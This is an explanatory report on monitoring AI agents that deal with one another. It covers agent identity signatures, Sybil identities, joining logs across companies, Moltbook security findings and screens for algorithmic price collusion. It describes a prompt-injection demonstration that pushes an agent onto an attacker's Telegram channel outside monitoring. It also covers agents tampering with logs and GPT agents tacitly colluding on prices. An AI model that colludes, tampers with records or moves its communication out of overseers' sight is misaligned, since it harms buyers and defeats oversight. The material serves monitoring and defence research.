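A basic signature names the website but not the page or the content of the message, so anyone who intercepts a request can reuse its signature on a different request to the same site. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours to limit this. An agent can choose to sign more, including a short code calculated from the message, which would no longer match if someone altered the text. Monitoring negotiations would need this option, because a basic signature does not prove what price an agent offered.

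A valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether it has permission to act. It also doesn't show that the agent is still following its principal's instructions, because an agent that has obeyed a hidden command on a web page will sign its next request as before.

The scheme is also less specific than the instance identifiers in *IDs for AI Systems*. The operator signs the requests with its key, so a thousand households that use one company's shopping agent may all appear under one address. The operator could give each household its own key, but Meunier and Major warn against tying keys to individual people, because websites could use such keys to track them. To tell the households apart, a monitor would need the operator's records.

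Chains of agents raise a similar difficulty. If a person's agent browses the web through a company's remote browser, both the agent and the browser can sign the request. The signatures show that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. The draft leaves delegation to a future standard.

### What is in use in late 2026

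Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the company HUMAN Security that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, or almost eighty-fold. The percentage is probably so large because there was little of this traffic at the start, so we can infer little from it about the agents' share of all traffic.

Some large companies already use Web Bot Auth. OpenAI signs requests from its Operator agent and Google is experimenting with signatures, according to *web-bot-auth*, a post on a personal blog. The same post lists Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud business and the hosting company Vercel among the companies that check signatures. Akamai, which delivers web pages for other companies, also checks them, and lets each customer decide whether to allow, challenge, delay or block a verified bot. A few intermediaries can therefore check signatures for many websites without each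 site building its own system.

These intermediaries also keep registries. An entry in Cloudflare's bot directory gives the bot's name, its purpose and the address of its keys, and shows whether the operator controls the bot directly or end users can control it. This matters for monitoring because a single entry for a user-controlled bot may represent thousands of principals with different aims.

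Payment companies and agent protocols have their own schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses similar signatures to help merchants recognise approved shopping agents. Agents that use the Agent2Agent protocol publish cards listing their skills and how to reach them, and can sign those cards. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper on identifying and authorising agents within organisations. These efforts mainly help a business decide whether to deal with an agent. Monitoring a group also requires matching each agent's identities across schemes, and agents don't have to use the same identity throughout.

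The available adoption figures cover websites, not agents. Cloudflare's *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?* reports a scan of the 200,000 most visited domains, excluding types such as advertising servers that agents have little reason to visit. Of the domains scanned, 78% had a robots.txt file, the long-established way to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid. Newer standards were much rarer, and fewer than 15 sites had either of two newer files that describe a site's services to agents, according to a summary by sysdesign-wiki (2026). Cloudflare's tool also checks whether a site supports Web Bot Auth (webhosting.today, 2026), but counts of sites don't measure what share of agents sign their requests.

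The scan dates from April 2026, so adoption may have risen since. The standard is late. The blog post gives a deadline of April 30 for sending the specifications to the IETF's leadership, but the main protocol was still a working draft in September.

### Agents that nobody vouches for

A person who runs OpenClaw on a home computer has no deployer to issue an identifier. Web Bot Auth lets anyone with a website publish a key, but most households don't have a website. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests a free public issuer modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation that gives websites security certificates automatically and helped make encrypted connections normal. Banks and other services could then encourage people to use the issuer by restricting agents without an identifier.

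A free, automatic issuer of agent IDs would make honest agents easier to recognise. But it would have little basis for refusing harmful ones, because automatic checks can establish who controls an address but not what that party intends. An agent can also avoid the identification requirement by using a website through an ordinary browser, as a person would. Websites can try to detect this, but the tests become less reliable as agents improve. Companies that rent out computing power could notice a customer running thousands of agents and ask how the customer identifies them, but this would not cover an agent running on a laptop.

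If useful services refused every agent without a certificate from an approved deployer, people would have to use those deployers even when their products were unsuitable, for example because they worked poorly in the user's language. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends that services continue to admit agents without identifiers, and ask for identifiers mainly when an agent moves large sums or contacts people. This is a sensible compromise for access, but it leaves monitoring incomplete. The missing agents won't be a random sample, because anyone planning to break the rules has the most reason to stay unidentified.

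Nor can a monitor treat every unsigned request as suspicious. Most web requests carry no signature, and many come from people.

### One owner posing as many

In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities to look like many separate parties. The retailer with ten selling agents could do this to simulate competition, and an agent with a record of cheating could do it to start again under a new name. Having many agents is not suspicious in itself. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, registered accounts far outnumbered their human owners.

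Meunier and Major designed Web Bot Auth for honest operators who want websites to recognise them. They acknowledge that an agent can abandon one address and set up another, and the scheme does not try to prevent this. One owner can also publish several sets of keys at different addresses on a single website, each of which counts as a separate identifier. A monitor could group identifiers by website, but that would wrongly combine unrelated customers of the same hosting company and fail to link ten websites registered by one owner.

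The proposed fix is to link each identifier to an owner whose identity someone has verified, as banks do when they open accounts. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission similarly collects identifying information from traders above a certain size so that it can combine their positions across accounts and brokers. *Visibility into AI Agents* cites this as a case where a regulator needs records that identify people. Grouping the marketplace's agents by owner in the same way would show that one company sells 40% of the kettles.

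Limiting the check to large traders protects everyone else's privacy, but it creates a loophole. Suppose a marketplace verifies the owner of any agent that sells more than 1,000 kettles a day. An owner with ten agents could sell 900 through each, or 9,000 in total, without triggering a check. The marketplace can't add up the ten figures unless it already knows that the agents share an owner. Closing the loophole means verifying small sellers too, who would then lose some anonymity.

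Verified owners can also lend their identifiers. *IDs for AI Systems* compares this to an adult buying alcohol for a minor. The lender risks a damaged reputation, which may deter a company with an established business but not someone who opened an account just to lend its identifier. Shell companies create the same problem, since one person may control ten properly registered companies that each own an agent. Verification makes false identities more expensive but doesn't rule them out. It could stop someone from creating a million fake shoppers but do little to stop them from creating ten fake sellers in a profitable market.

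### Stolen and outdated identities

*IDs for AI Systems* describes three attacks on an identifier. An attacker can alter it on its way to the recipient, create a false one in someone else's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and digital signatures protect against forgery. To stop someone from reusing a genuine identifier, the deployer has to bind it to the particular message the agent sent.

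All of these defences fail if a thief has the private key. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that schemes relying on certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' keys, inherit those authorities' known security weaknesses. For monitoring, this can be worse than a missing record, because a log full of valid signatures could point to an innocent company, which might lack the expertise to show that the identity system had failed. Investigators therefore need other evidence before they blame the owner of an identifier.

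Short-lived credentials reduce the damage. If a signature expires after a minute, an attacker has little time to reuse it. This doesn't stop a thief who can sign new requests with the private key, so websites also need to refresh their copies of public keys often. Frequent refreshing makes them more dependent on the operator's key directory. If the directory goes offline, websites whose copies have expired may all become unable to verify that operator's agents at about the same time. To prevent this, Meunier and Major tell websites not to discard a saved key merely because a refresh has failed, but this rule also gives a thief more time to use a stolen key.

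An agent can also change while its identifier stays the same, because its operator can install a new model or rewrite its instructions. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests borrowing methods from software attestation, which uses cryptography to show what program is running. These methods could detect a changed program, but not a change in behaviour that comes from the agent's memory.

### No authority that everyone trusts

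A signature shows that the holder of a key sent a message, but someone still has to decide which holders to trust. *IDs for AI Systems* lists trust in the issuer as a condition for relying on an identifier, and leaves the problem of establishing that trust to later work. Web Bot Auth leaves the decision to each website. Anyone can run a registry of agents, even as a file in a public code repository, and Guerreiro and colleagues warn that malicious operators may register details that are not theirs.

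Standards bodies are considering several ways to establish trust in an agent. Pauly (2026) asked an IETF working group in February whether to adopt a proposal that supports four ways of distributing keys. At one extreme, an agent sends a key without a name, which lets a website recognise a returning visitor without learning who it is. At the other, the agent presents a chain of certificates in which each authority vouches for the next. This flexibility would make the standard easier to adopt, but two websites could reasonably judge the same agent differently.

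A single global authority would remove such disagreements, but it would also have the power to exclude agents from much of the web, and governments and large companies would have strong reasons to try to control it. Having several authorities spreads that power but lets an operator choose the least demanding one.

Identifying agents is easiest where someone already governs them. A company can issue identifiers to its own agents and keep a complete list. The operator of a shared marketplace can verify owners and turn away sellers who refuse to register. Reid and colleagues count agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other safeguards need. Their absence is most serious in the open setting, where no one can make registration a condition of entry. If one website discovers that an agent cheats, Web Bot Auth provides no way for it to warn other sites.

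## Recording and joining what passes between agents

An identifier helps an investigator only if somebody has stored it with a record of what the agent did. When agents from two companies deal with each other, each company usually keeps its own activity log, and neither log covers the whole exchange.

### What a log should contain

Reid and colleagues recommend logging each agent's actions, the messages it passes on, its intermediate outputs and the context it was working from, so that investigators can reconstruct how a failure happened. For dealings between companies, that means recording the text of every message, every bid, order and payment, the time of each, and identifiers for the agent, its counterparty and its principal. The log should also include the versions of the model and instructions, since the identifier may stay the same when they change.

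Each task needs its own record of the principal. If ten employees share one purchasing agent and it pays through a single company account, a log of payments won't show whose order the agent was filling.

An agent's memory is easy to overlook when recording its interactions. Suppose an agent reads a false product warning on a web page on Monday, stores it, and repeats it to another company's agent on Thursday. To someone who sees only Thursday's messages, the agent would seem to have made the warning up. With a record of what the agent wrote to memory and later read back, an investigator could trace the warning to the web page. Reid and colleagues also suggest taint tracing, in which software tags each piece of information with its origin and carries the tag through every later step. This is harder with language models than with ordinary programs because a model blends everything it has read,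 so a cautious tracing system may end up putting the same tag on all of the model's output.

Even a complete log may not reveal a single cause. For example, no single price change raised the two kettle sellers' prices to £30. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, and say investigators can attribute such an outcome only to the participating agents as a group.

### Who can keep the records

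Several organisations handle parts of an agent's activity, and each sees something different.

| Keeper | What it can usually see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Its own agent's instructions, messages, memory and tool calls | The counterparty's instructions and memory |
| Tool provider, such as a payment service | Requests from many companies' agents, with times and amounts | The negotiation that led to a request |
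| Platform, such as a marketplace | Messages, bids and prices from every participant | Agents' internal records, and contact outside the platform |
| Compute provider | Which customer rents machines, how many and for how long | The content of messages |

A company that runs a model for its customers over the internet can see the text going into and out of that model. If a buyer's agent and a seller's agent both use the model, the company handles both halves of the negotiation, though it may not know that they belong to the same negotiation. The company can't see this text when people download the model and run it themselves. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that incident reporting should therefore cover everyone involved in supplying and deploying a model, as well as its developer.

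NIST's report AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), lists this division of knowledge among the obstacles to monitoring. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. According to the report, developers, hosts and providers each hold only part of the information. Employers may have none when staff use AI services through personal accounts. The report covers AI systems in general and records what practitioners find difficult, but does not measure how common each difficulty is.

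The deployer's log is the most detailed, but the deployer also has the most to lose from what it contains. A platform's operator has less information about each agent but can see both sides of the interaction, and may have less reason to protect either. An investigator would want both the deployer's and the platform's records.

### One purchase across two companies

Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchase in which a company authorised its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace. Partway through several days of negotiation, a manager noticed that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrected it. The agent had checked its limit only at the start, so it closed a deal above $10,000.

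Suppose the agent agreed to pay $14,000. The main records might look like this:

| Record | Held by | Content | Preceding record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Buyer | Monday 09:00: agent starts the task and reads a limit of $20,000 | None |
| A2 | Buyer | Wednesday 10:02: agent accepts seven servers for $14,000 | A1 |
| B1 | Seller | Wednesday 10:02: selling agent receives the acceptance | A2 |
| B2 | Seller | Wednesday 10:03: selling agent reserves stock and books delivery | B1 |
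| C1 | Payment service | Wednesday 10:03: service charges the buyer $14,000 | A2 |

An investigator could join them as follows.

1. When the buyer's agent starts the task, its software generates a long random trace number and adds it to every record of the task.
2. Each record also has its own number and the number of the record that led to it.
3. The acceptance message carries the trace number and the label A2. The seller's software copies both into B1. The payment request carries them too, so the payment service can copy them into C1.
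4. Each company signs its own segment of the trace with a private key.
5. The investigator asks all three companies for records with that trace number, checks the signatures and puts the records in order.

On Tuesday the buyer's access system logged the manager's change to the limit. This entry is the most important record, but it isn't in the table. It has no trace number because no agent took part in the change, so the investigator has to find it by searching for the agent's name.

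The buyer could discover the overspending from its own records, but it needs the seller's records to learn whether the servers have shipped and whether both agents understood the terms the same way. Reid and colleagues warn that a field such as "deadline" can mean different things to two companies. If the buyer's log lists June 5 as the day the servers should arrive, and the seller's lists it as the day they should leave the warehouse, neither log looks wrong until someone compares them.

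### Telemetry standards

Telemetry is the measurements and records that a computer system produces about its own operation, and OpenTelemetry is an open standard for it. An OpenTelemetry trace consists of timed steps called spans, and most of the records in the table above could be spans. The standard now has a vocabulary for AI applications. Siddharth, Garai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* that each use of an agent, model or tool becomes a span, while the time taken and the amount of text processed become metrics. With shared names, one analysis program can read logs from agents that different companies built.

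Agents' logs still have to be joined even if they share a format. Siddharth and colleagues built a system at IBM in which six agents help engineers monitor computer systems. Five of the agents record their model and tool calls using OpenTelemetry, but each writes its own log. To follow a request, an engineer has to join the logs of every agent it reached. If the agents sent trace details with their messages, the engineer could follow the request directly, but they don't yet do this. Joining logs is easiest when one company controls all the agents, as IBM does here. Two competitors would also have to agree on who generates the trace number and who may ask for the matching records.

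The standard vocabulary also has few terms for permission. A span can show that one agent sent a customer's address to another, but not whether the customer agreed to it. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, 2026) extends OpenTelemetry with labels for the data's sensitivity, its legal jurisdiction and the agents it has passed through. In the paper's example, an ordering agent sends a European customer's details to a shipping agent, which forwards them to an analytics agent in the United States. The extended record shows this whole route. A separate check on each transfer finds nothing wrong, because the first stays in Europe and the second no longer shows where the data came from.

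Pathak and Jain tested this on five agents that processed orders for an online shop, introducing 25 violations into each of ten runs. Their system blocked 98.3% of the violations, compared with 78.8% for software that checked each agent separately. That software had no access to the record of the data's route, so most of the difference probably comes from that record. The researchers had also written rules for the violations in advance, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would handle harms that nobody has anticipated.

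Because of storage costs, many companies keep only a sample of their traces. If two companies each keep a random 10%, both will have kept their records of a given deal only 1% of the time. They can instead choose by trace number, for example by keeping every trace whose number ends in zero, so that both keep the same 10%.

### Where the chain breaks

Traces probably break most often because the other company's software ignores the trace number and starts a new one. The investigator then has to match records by time and content. Suppose a marketplace handles 600 orders a minute, and the two companies' clocks may differ by up to two seconds in either direction. An order in one log could match any of about 40 in the other. The price and product will usually identify the right one, but not when many agents are buying the same kettle at the same price.

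Even a single organisation can struggle to establish the order in which its agents acted. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging across scattered computers as a barrier to monitoring, and cite research showing that communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant. If two selling agents change their prices within milliseconds of each other, the logs may not show which changed first.

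The chain can also break when work passes to a third company. If the server seller asks a delivery firm's agent to arrange transport and doesn't pass on the trace number, the buyer's investigator may not know the delivery firm has relevant records. Stored memory causes a similar break, because an agent that acts on a note it saved on Monday during Thursday's task will usually do so under a new trace number.

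Agents can also leave the monitored channel. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which the security company Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an OpenClaw agent open a new connection to the messaging service Telegram and take messages from an attacker's bot. A marketplace that logged every message on its own system would have no record of that conversation. The agent's deployer might have one if its software logged every outgoing connection.

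### What a signature proves

A signature on a log segment ties the records to a key and shows that nobody has altered them since, but it doesn't prove that they are true. Reid and colleagues describe the signature as a commitment by the company, which has vouched for its account and can't later produce a different one without contradicting itself.

Suppose a selling agent offers a kettle for £30, but the shop's log records £25. The shop can still put a valid signature on the false record. If the buyer's signed log records £30, an investigator knows that one log is wrong but not which. Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents issue a structured statement of the terms before committing to a deal. If each also signs the other's statement, neither can easily dispute the price afterwards. This works because buyers and sellers have opposing interests, whereas two colluding sellers can sign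 the same false statement.

Signing each record separately doesn't reveal whether any are missing. A common remedy is to include in each record a short code calculated from the record before it, so that removing one breaks the sequence. The log's owner could still recalculate all the codes and sign everything again. If the owner deposits the latest code with an outsider every hour, it can rewrite only the records made since the last deposit without being noticed. Agents can tamper with records too, as some did in the Hugging Face incident, so the log should be kept where they can't write to it.

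An event that nobody recorded leaves no break in the log's sequence, so Pathak and Jain looked for such omissions with a statistical model of the usual order of events. An ordering agent might normally start, check the order, choose a warehouse and confirm, so a confirmation without a check would be suspicious. The method caught 92.3% of omissions, while counting events caught 71%. It failed mainly when agents retried a task or switched to a backup plan in ways not found in the training data, which was 8,000 ordinary traces from one shop's system. An investigator looking at an unfamiliar company would have no such data.

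In the same tests, the system recognised 98.7% of forged records. When it blocked high-risk operations that it couldn't verify, 1.3% of forgeries got through, but the service's availability fell by 8.2% during the attack. When it let unverified operations continue, availability didn't fall, but 18.4% of forgeries got through.

### The arithmetic of coverage

Much of the evidence about a group is missing when some of its members keep no log. Let *c* be the share of agents that a monitor can see, and suppose that agents meet at random. In a group of *n* agents, the monitor sees all of them with probability *c*^*n* and at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *c*)^*n*.

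| Agents in the group | All visible, 60% coverage | At least one visible, 60% coverage | All visible, 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 84% | 81% |
| 3 | 22% | 94% | 73% |
| 5 | 8% | 99% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.6% | Over 99.9% | 35% |

To see every member in half of all groups of five, the monitor would need to cover 87% of agents.

The effect of missing logs depends on the harm. A message between two colluding agents appears in both agents' logs, so one accurate log is enough, and 60% coverage could expose up to 84% of such pairs. Tracing a false instruction through five agents requires all five logs, which the monitor would have only 8% of the time. The monitor would also need a trace number to join them. If 70% of handovers keep that number, it is kept through all four 24% of the time. Combining the two percentages, complete, joined records would exist for only about 2% of such chains.

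Real agents don't meet at random. If all the logged agents trade on one marketplace and deal only with each other, the monitor records both sides of 60% of transactions and nothing of the rest. Coverage also depends on how active the agents are. If the unlogged 40% of agents are each five times as active as the others, but agents otherwise meet at random, the monitor records both sides of only 5% of transactions and at least one side of 41%. A deployer that reports the share of its agents under monitoring should therefore also report the share of transactions monitored.

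### Pooling data across organisations

Some patterns don't appear in any single log. Suppose twenty companies run shopping agents, and on one afternoon 400 of each company's customers switch to the same energy supplier. Each company would see nothing unusual in its own log, but the supplier would have to handle 8,000 switches. Ecosystem-level telemetry would reveal the surge by adding up the companies' hourly totals, without collecting customers' names or agents' messages.

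Totals are enough to raise an alarm but seldom enough to explain it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) distinguishes monitoring, which looks for warning signs, from auditing, which examines records in depth once there is a reason to. A pool could work the same way, collecting a few numbers from every participant and full logs only after an alarm. It would still need common rules for counting. If the buyer's deployer, the seller's deployer and the marketplace all report the same sale, the pool will count it three times unless it can match the reports.

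When a single organisation runs all the agents, it can hold the pooled data. It already has the logs, though it may not use them well. Participants in the NIST workshops said practitioners should think harder about what telemetry shows about patterns of use.

On a shared platform, the operator is the obvious party to hold the records, and Reid and colleagues propose that it watch for synchronised price moves and for many agents switching at once. They also want the platform's rules to require participants to hand over monitoring data on their own agents. A voluntary scheme would be weak against collusion, because companies profit when their agents collude. The operator may have a similar conflict of interest, since a marketplace that takes a 10% commission earns £3 on a kettle sold at £30 and £2.20 on one sold at £22.

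Participants could instead set up a joint body. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by the bank messaging network Swift, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns but not customer data. The banks had a common interest in detecting fraud because they all lose from it, but colluding retailers have no such interest in detecting collusion. A regulator would be better placed to hold data on collusion, if it had the legal power to collect the data and staff who could interpret it.

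Reid and colleagues point out that in the open setting no platform sits between the participants, so there is no single place to watch them all from and no operator to do it. Several companies can see part of what happens. With Mastercard's agent payments, the merchant and the banks on both sides can tell that an agent made the purchase, but a payment record doesn't include the negotiation. A company that checks signed web requests can follow an agent across its customers' websites but not elsewhere. The provider of a popular model handles text from many agents but none from its rivals' models.

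These companies could pool their records. Reid and colleagues mention methods for combining data from volunteers and for detecting patterns from partial records, but say these are at an early stage. Rao and colleagues report that organisations gain little by disclosing incidents, and that much of the useful information is proprietary. Privacy law and promises to customers can also prevent organisations from sharing logs. Matias and Zhang say that there are no standards for AI incidents, and that New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced models, gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting them.

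### What outsiders learned about Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for agents, shows how much an outsider can learn from public records. For *When Agents Talk* (2026), the security company 10a Labs collected 228,684 posts that about 39,500 accounts had published there over 17 days in January and February 2026. A language model sorted the posts, and human experts reviewed a sample of about 400.

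The model classed 18.28% of the posts as harmful. Most of these were in a category for manipulative language, which 10a Labs warns the model may have flagged too often. The model classed 1.48% of the posts, or 3,378, as malicious, such as attempts to steal passwords or persuade agents to run dangerous commands. This figure is more reliable because a cybersecurity expert checked these posts by hand. Reid and colleagues cite another study that found 506 attempts to plant instructions for other agents in 72 hours, including 60 duplicate posts from one source.

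10a Labs found two spam campaigns, which peaked at about 5,000 posts in a minute. An outsider could detect these bursts from the timing of posts, without knowing who owned the accounts.

Public posts couldn't show whether any agent obeyed the malicious instructions. That evidence would be in the logs of the agents or of the services they used. 10a Labs also couldn't tell which posts came from agents, because people could publish through agent accounts. Fortune (2026) quotes Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz as saying that the site had no way of checking whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

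The number of people who owned Moltbook's agents became known only through a security failure. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the company's researchers found a database key in code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. The key gave access to the whole database, which listed 1.5 million registered agents and 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. The number per owner may vary widely, since the site didn't limit registrations and one person could create millions of accounts with a simple program.

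Moltbook's operator could therefore group accounts by owner, while researchers who had only the posts could not. But the same failure made the operator's records less trustworthy, because the key let anyone change the database as well as read it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* notes that the exposed data included the tokens that proved each agent's identity, so an attacker could have edited or deleted posts in an agent's name. A post from that period is weak evidence that the named agent wrote it.

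### Counting the tools that agents use

Outsiders can also measure what agents are able to do. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, and developers publish the connecting programs, called MCP servers, on public sites. For the UK AI Security Institute study *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 and used software to classify them by what they do and what kind of work they support.

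Tools for software development made up 67% of the total and 90% of downloads. Over the 16 months, tools that act on the world, for example by editing files or sending emails, rose from 27% to 65% of use, as estimated from downloads. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same research, reports that the number of servers that could make payments grew from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. Many handled cryptocurrency, where a mistaken payment may be impossible to reverse.

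This method needs no cooperation from deployers and can give early warning. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in the data in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added their own versions. The research was part of a collaboration with the Bank of England. A financial regulator could use such counts to decide which kinds of agent to examine first.

But downloads are only a rough measure of use. Stein had download figures for 42,498 tools, about 24% of the total, and couldn't see whether anyone ran a tool after downloading it. A company might download a payment tool once and use it for a million purchases, or download it every night for an automated test and never pay anyone. The study also leaves out private tools, which large companies may use for their most valuable transactions. And because it counts tools instead of interactions, it can't show which agents deal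 with one another, so a thousand new payment servers could be separate experiments or the start of a market in which agents routinely pay each other.

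## Finding collusion and market distortion in prices and trades

Prices and trades are often easier to collect than agents' logs. Anyone can look up what a shop charges for a kettle, and a marketplace has a record of every sale it handles. A monitor that uses this data can look for tacit collusion, which leaves no messages to read. Another advantage is that the agent doesn't write these records. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks records from exchanges and brokers above a trading agent's own account of what it did. In the paper's invented example, the agent's records show a holding of 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800.

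### The profit-gain index

In a simulation, researchers can measure collusion with a profit-gain index, which compares the sellers' profit with two benchmarks:

*G* = (π − π_C) / (π_M − π_C)

Here π is the sellers' average profit, π_C is their profit under competition, and π_M is what they would earn if a single owner set all their prices. Under competition, each seller charges the price that earns it the most given its rivals' prices. The index is 0 when π equals π_C and 1 when π equals π_M.

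Suppose two shops sell kettles, and each kettle costs the shop £20. When both shops charge *p* pounds, each sells 260 − 5*p* kettles a day. Suppose also that competition would bring the price down to £22.

| Price at both shops | Kettles sold per shop | Daily profit per shop | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| £22 (competitive) | 150 | £300 | 0 |
| £29 | 115 | £1,035 | 0.75 |
| £30 | 110 | £1,100 | 0.82 |
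| £36 (monopoly) | 80 | £1,280 | 1 |
| £42 | 50 | £1,100 | 0.82 |

A price halfway between the benchmarks already gives the shops three quarters of the extra profit. The index is also the same at £30 and £42, although buyers are much worse off at £42, so researchers need to report prices as well as the index.

Outside a simulation, an investigator sees the £30 price but may not know what the shops paid for the kettles. If the wholesale price had risen from £20 to £28, competition might also produce a price of £30, and the index would be 0 instead of 0.82. To find the monopoly benchmark, the investigator would also have to know how many people would buy at prices that no shop has charged. Economists can estimate this demand from past price changes, but two competent experts could easily disagree about the result. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*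 goes a little too far when it concludes that nobody can measure collusive profits in real markets because nobody knows the demand function.

### Pricing agents in simulated markets

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents sell competing products for 300 rounds. Each round, each agent set a price, then learned the other's price and its own sales and profit. The agents could leave notes for themselves but couldn't message each other. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation, or of the rival also being software.

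The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. One version repeated that profit came first, while the other noted that undercutting a rival usually brings more sales. Prices rose above the competitive level with both versions. With the profit-first version, profits came close to the monopoly level, and in some runs the agents charged more than a monopolist would.

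The agents avoided undercutting each other partly because they reacted to each other's prices. For every £1 that a rival cut from its price, an agent charged about 10p less in the next round if it had the profit-first instructions, and about 2p less if it had the other version. When the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with advice to avoid price wars, the agent set higher prices. The prospect of a price war therefore seems to explain some of the restraint. But the reactions were small on average, and a monitor that looked only for dramatic price wars would miss them.

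Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with the newer GPT-5.2 and again found prices above the competitive level. The result also held when demand varied at random, when one product was better than the other, and when the two agents had different instructions. In that last case, the agent told about undercutting earned more than the agent told to put profit first. Shops might therefore give their agents more aggressive instructions over time, which would weaken the collusion. However, both agents in that experiment still charged more than the competitive price.

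Agents in a simulation can arrive at high prices without a strategy of reward and punishment. Pierucci and colleagues cite research by Abada and Lambin suggesting that some apparent collusion among older learning algorithms happens because the algorithms don't explore enough alternatives. Buyers pay too much in either case, but the remedies differ. A developer could fix poor exploration with better training, while an agent that has correctly learned that price cuts are unprofitable would need different incentives.

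### German petrol stations

The strongest evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations that used older pricing software. No public list showed which stations used it, so *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) inferred this from prices.

Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, explain the method in a 2023 summary, also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team looked for sudden changes in four aspects of a station's pricing: how often it changed its price each day, how quickly it reacted to rivals, and how strongly its prices responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. It counted a station as using the software if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes happened in the summer of 2017.

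Stations that adopted the software might have become more profitable anyway. To allow for this, the researchers used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted it. Head offices may help pay for new technology, so a station was more likely to get the software if many others of its brand had it, for reasons unrelated to its own neighbourhood.

Margins, the gap between a station's price and its costs, rose only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, margins should have risen at stations without competitors too. Where every station had adopted the software, stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This fits the theory that sellers keep prices high by making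 price cuts unprofitable. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any petrol brand or software company.

The size of the increase is less certain than the pattern. The abstract of the published study gives no percentages. Clark and Ershov, describing the accepted version, report an increase of roughly 15% overall and almost 40% in two- and three-station areas where every station adopted. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) takes its lower figures from a 2020 draft: 9% for stations with competitors, and 28% in two-station areas where both adopted. It calls the evidence "weak positive", partly because nobody knew whether the stations used the same software. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) attributes the 28% figure to the published study, while a webinar notice from the Marketing Science Institute (2024) gives 30% for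 two- and three-station areas. For small areas where every station adopted, a range of 28% to 40% is safer than any single number. These are increases in margins, so if a station made 8 cents a litre, a 40% increase would add about 3 cents to the price.

The study shows that researchers can find a change in competition without seeing any messages or code, but that this can be slow. The first draft appeared three years after the software spread. The researchers needed detailed price data, which German law requires stations to report, and stations that had not adopted the software for comparison. If every seller in a country began using similar agents in the same month, there would be no comparison group.

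### Screens for live markets

A screen is a statistical test that picks out unusual markets for investigation. Investigators can run one without knowing the competitive price, because it tests for patterns that are more common when sellers collude.

Unusually steady prices are one such pattern. Colluding sellers have a reason to avoid changing their prices, since a rival might mistake a change for the start of a price war. Suppose a kettle costs £21, £24, £22, £25 and £23 on five days. The standard deviation is £1.41, or 6% of the average price. If the prices are instead £30, £30, £31, £30 and £29, the standard deviation is £0.63, or 2% of the average. A screen could flag markets where this percentage stays below a threshold for several weeks.

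Another screen looks for sellers that change their prices at the same time and in the same direction. Pierucci and colleagues used a version of this in a simulated market where firms chose how much to produce. They also looked for output levels that stayed unusually similar across firms, products dominated by one firm, and firms that specialised in one product. The last two patterns matter because rivals can collude by dividing up a market without agreeing on prices.

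In auctions, investigators can examine the losing bids. Suppose three builders regularly bid for road contracts. Honest bids might be £100,000, £103,000 and £112,000. If the builders take turns to win, the bids might be £100,000, £110,000 and £111,000, because the two losers want to stay safely above the chosen winner's bid. Investigators can also check whether the builders win in a regular order. According to Idowu and colleagues, electricity regulators routinely screen bids and prices for similar signs, including prices that bunch together and power companies that hold back capacity at the same time.

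Trades can reveal manipulation even when prices look normal. An analyst can draw each agent as a point and each sale as an arrow, then search for loops. Suppose agent A sells 100 digital tokens to B at £10 each, B sells them to C at £11, and C sells them back to A at £12. The three sales add up to £3,300 of trade and raise the price by 20%, but A holds the same tokens as before. If one person owns all three agents, they have created a false impression of demand at no cost except fees. An analyst who can't see who owns the agents can still find the loop, but needs verified identities to show that the agents had the same owner. Some loops are innocent. For example, a dealer may buy back stock it sold earlier.

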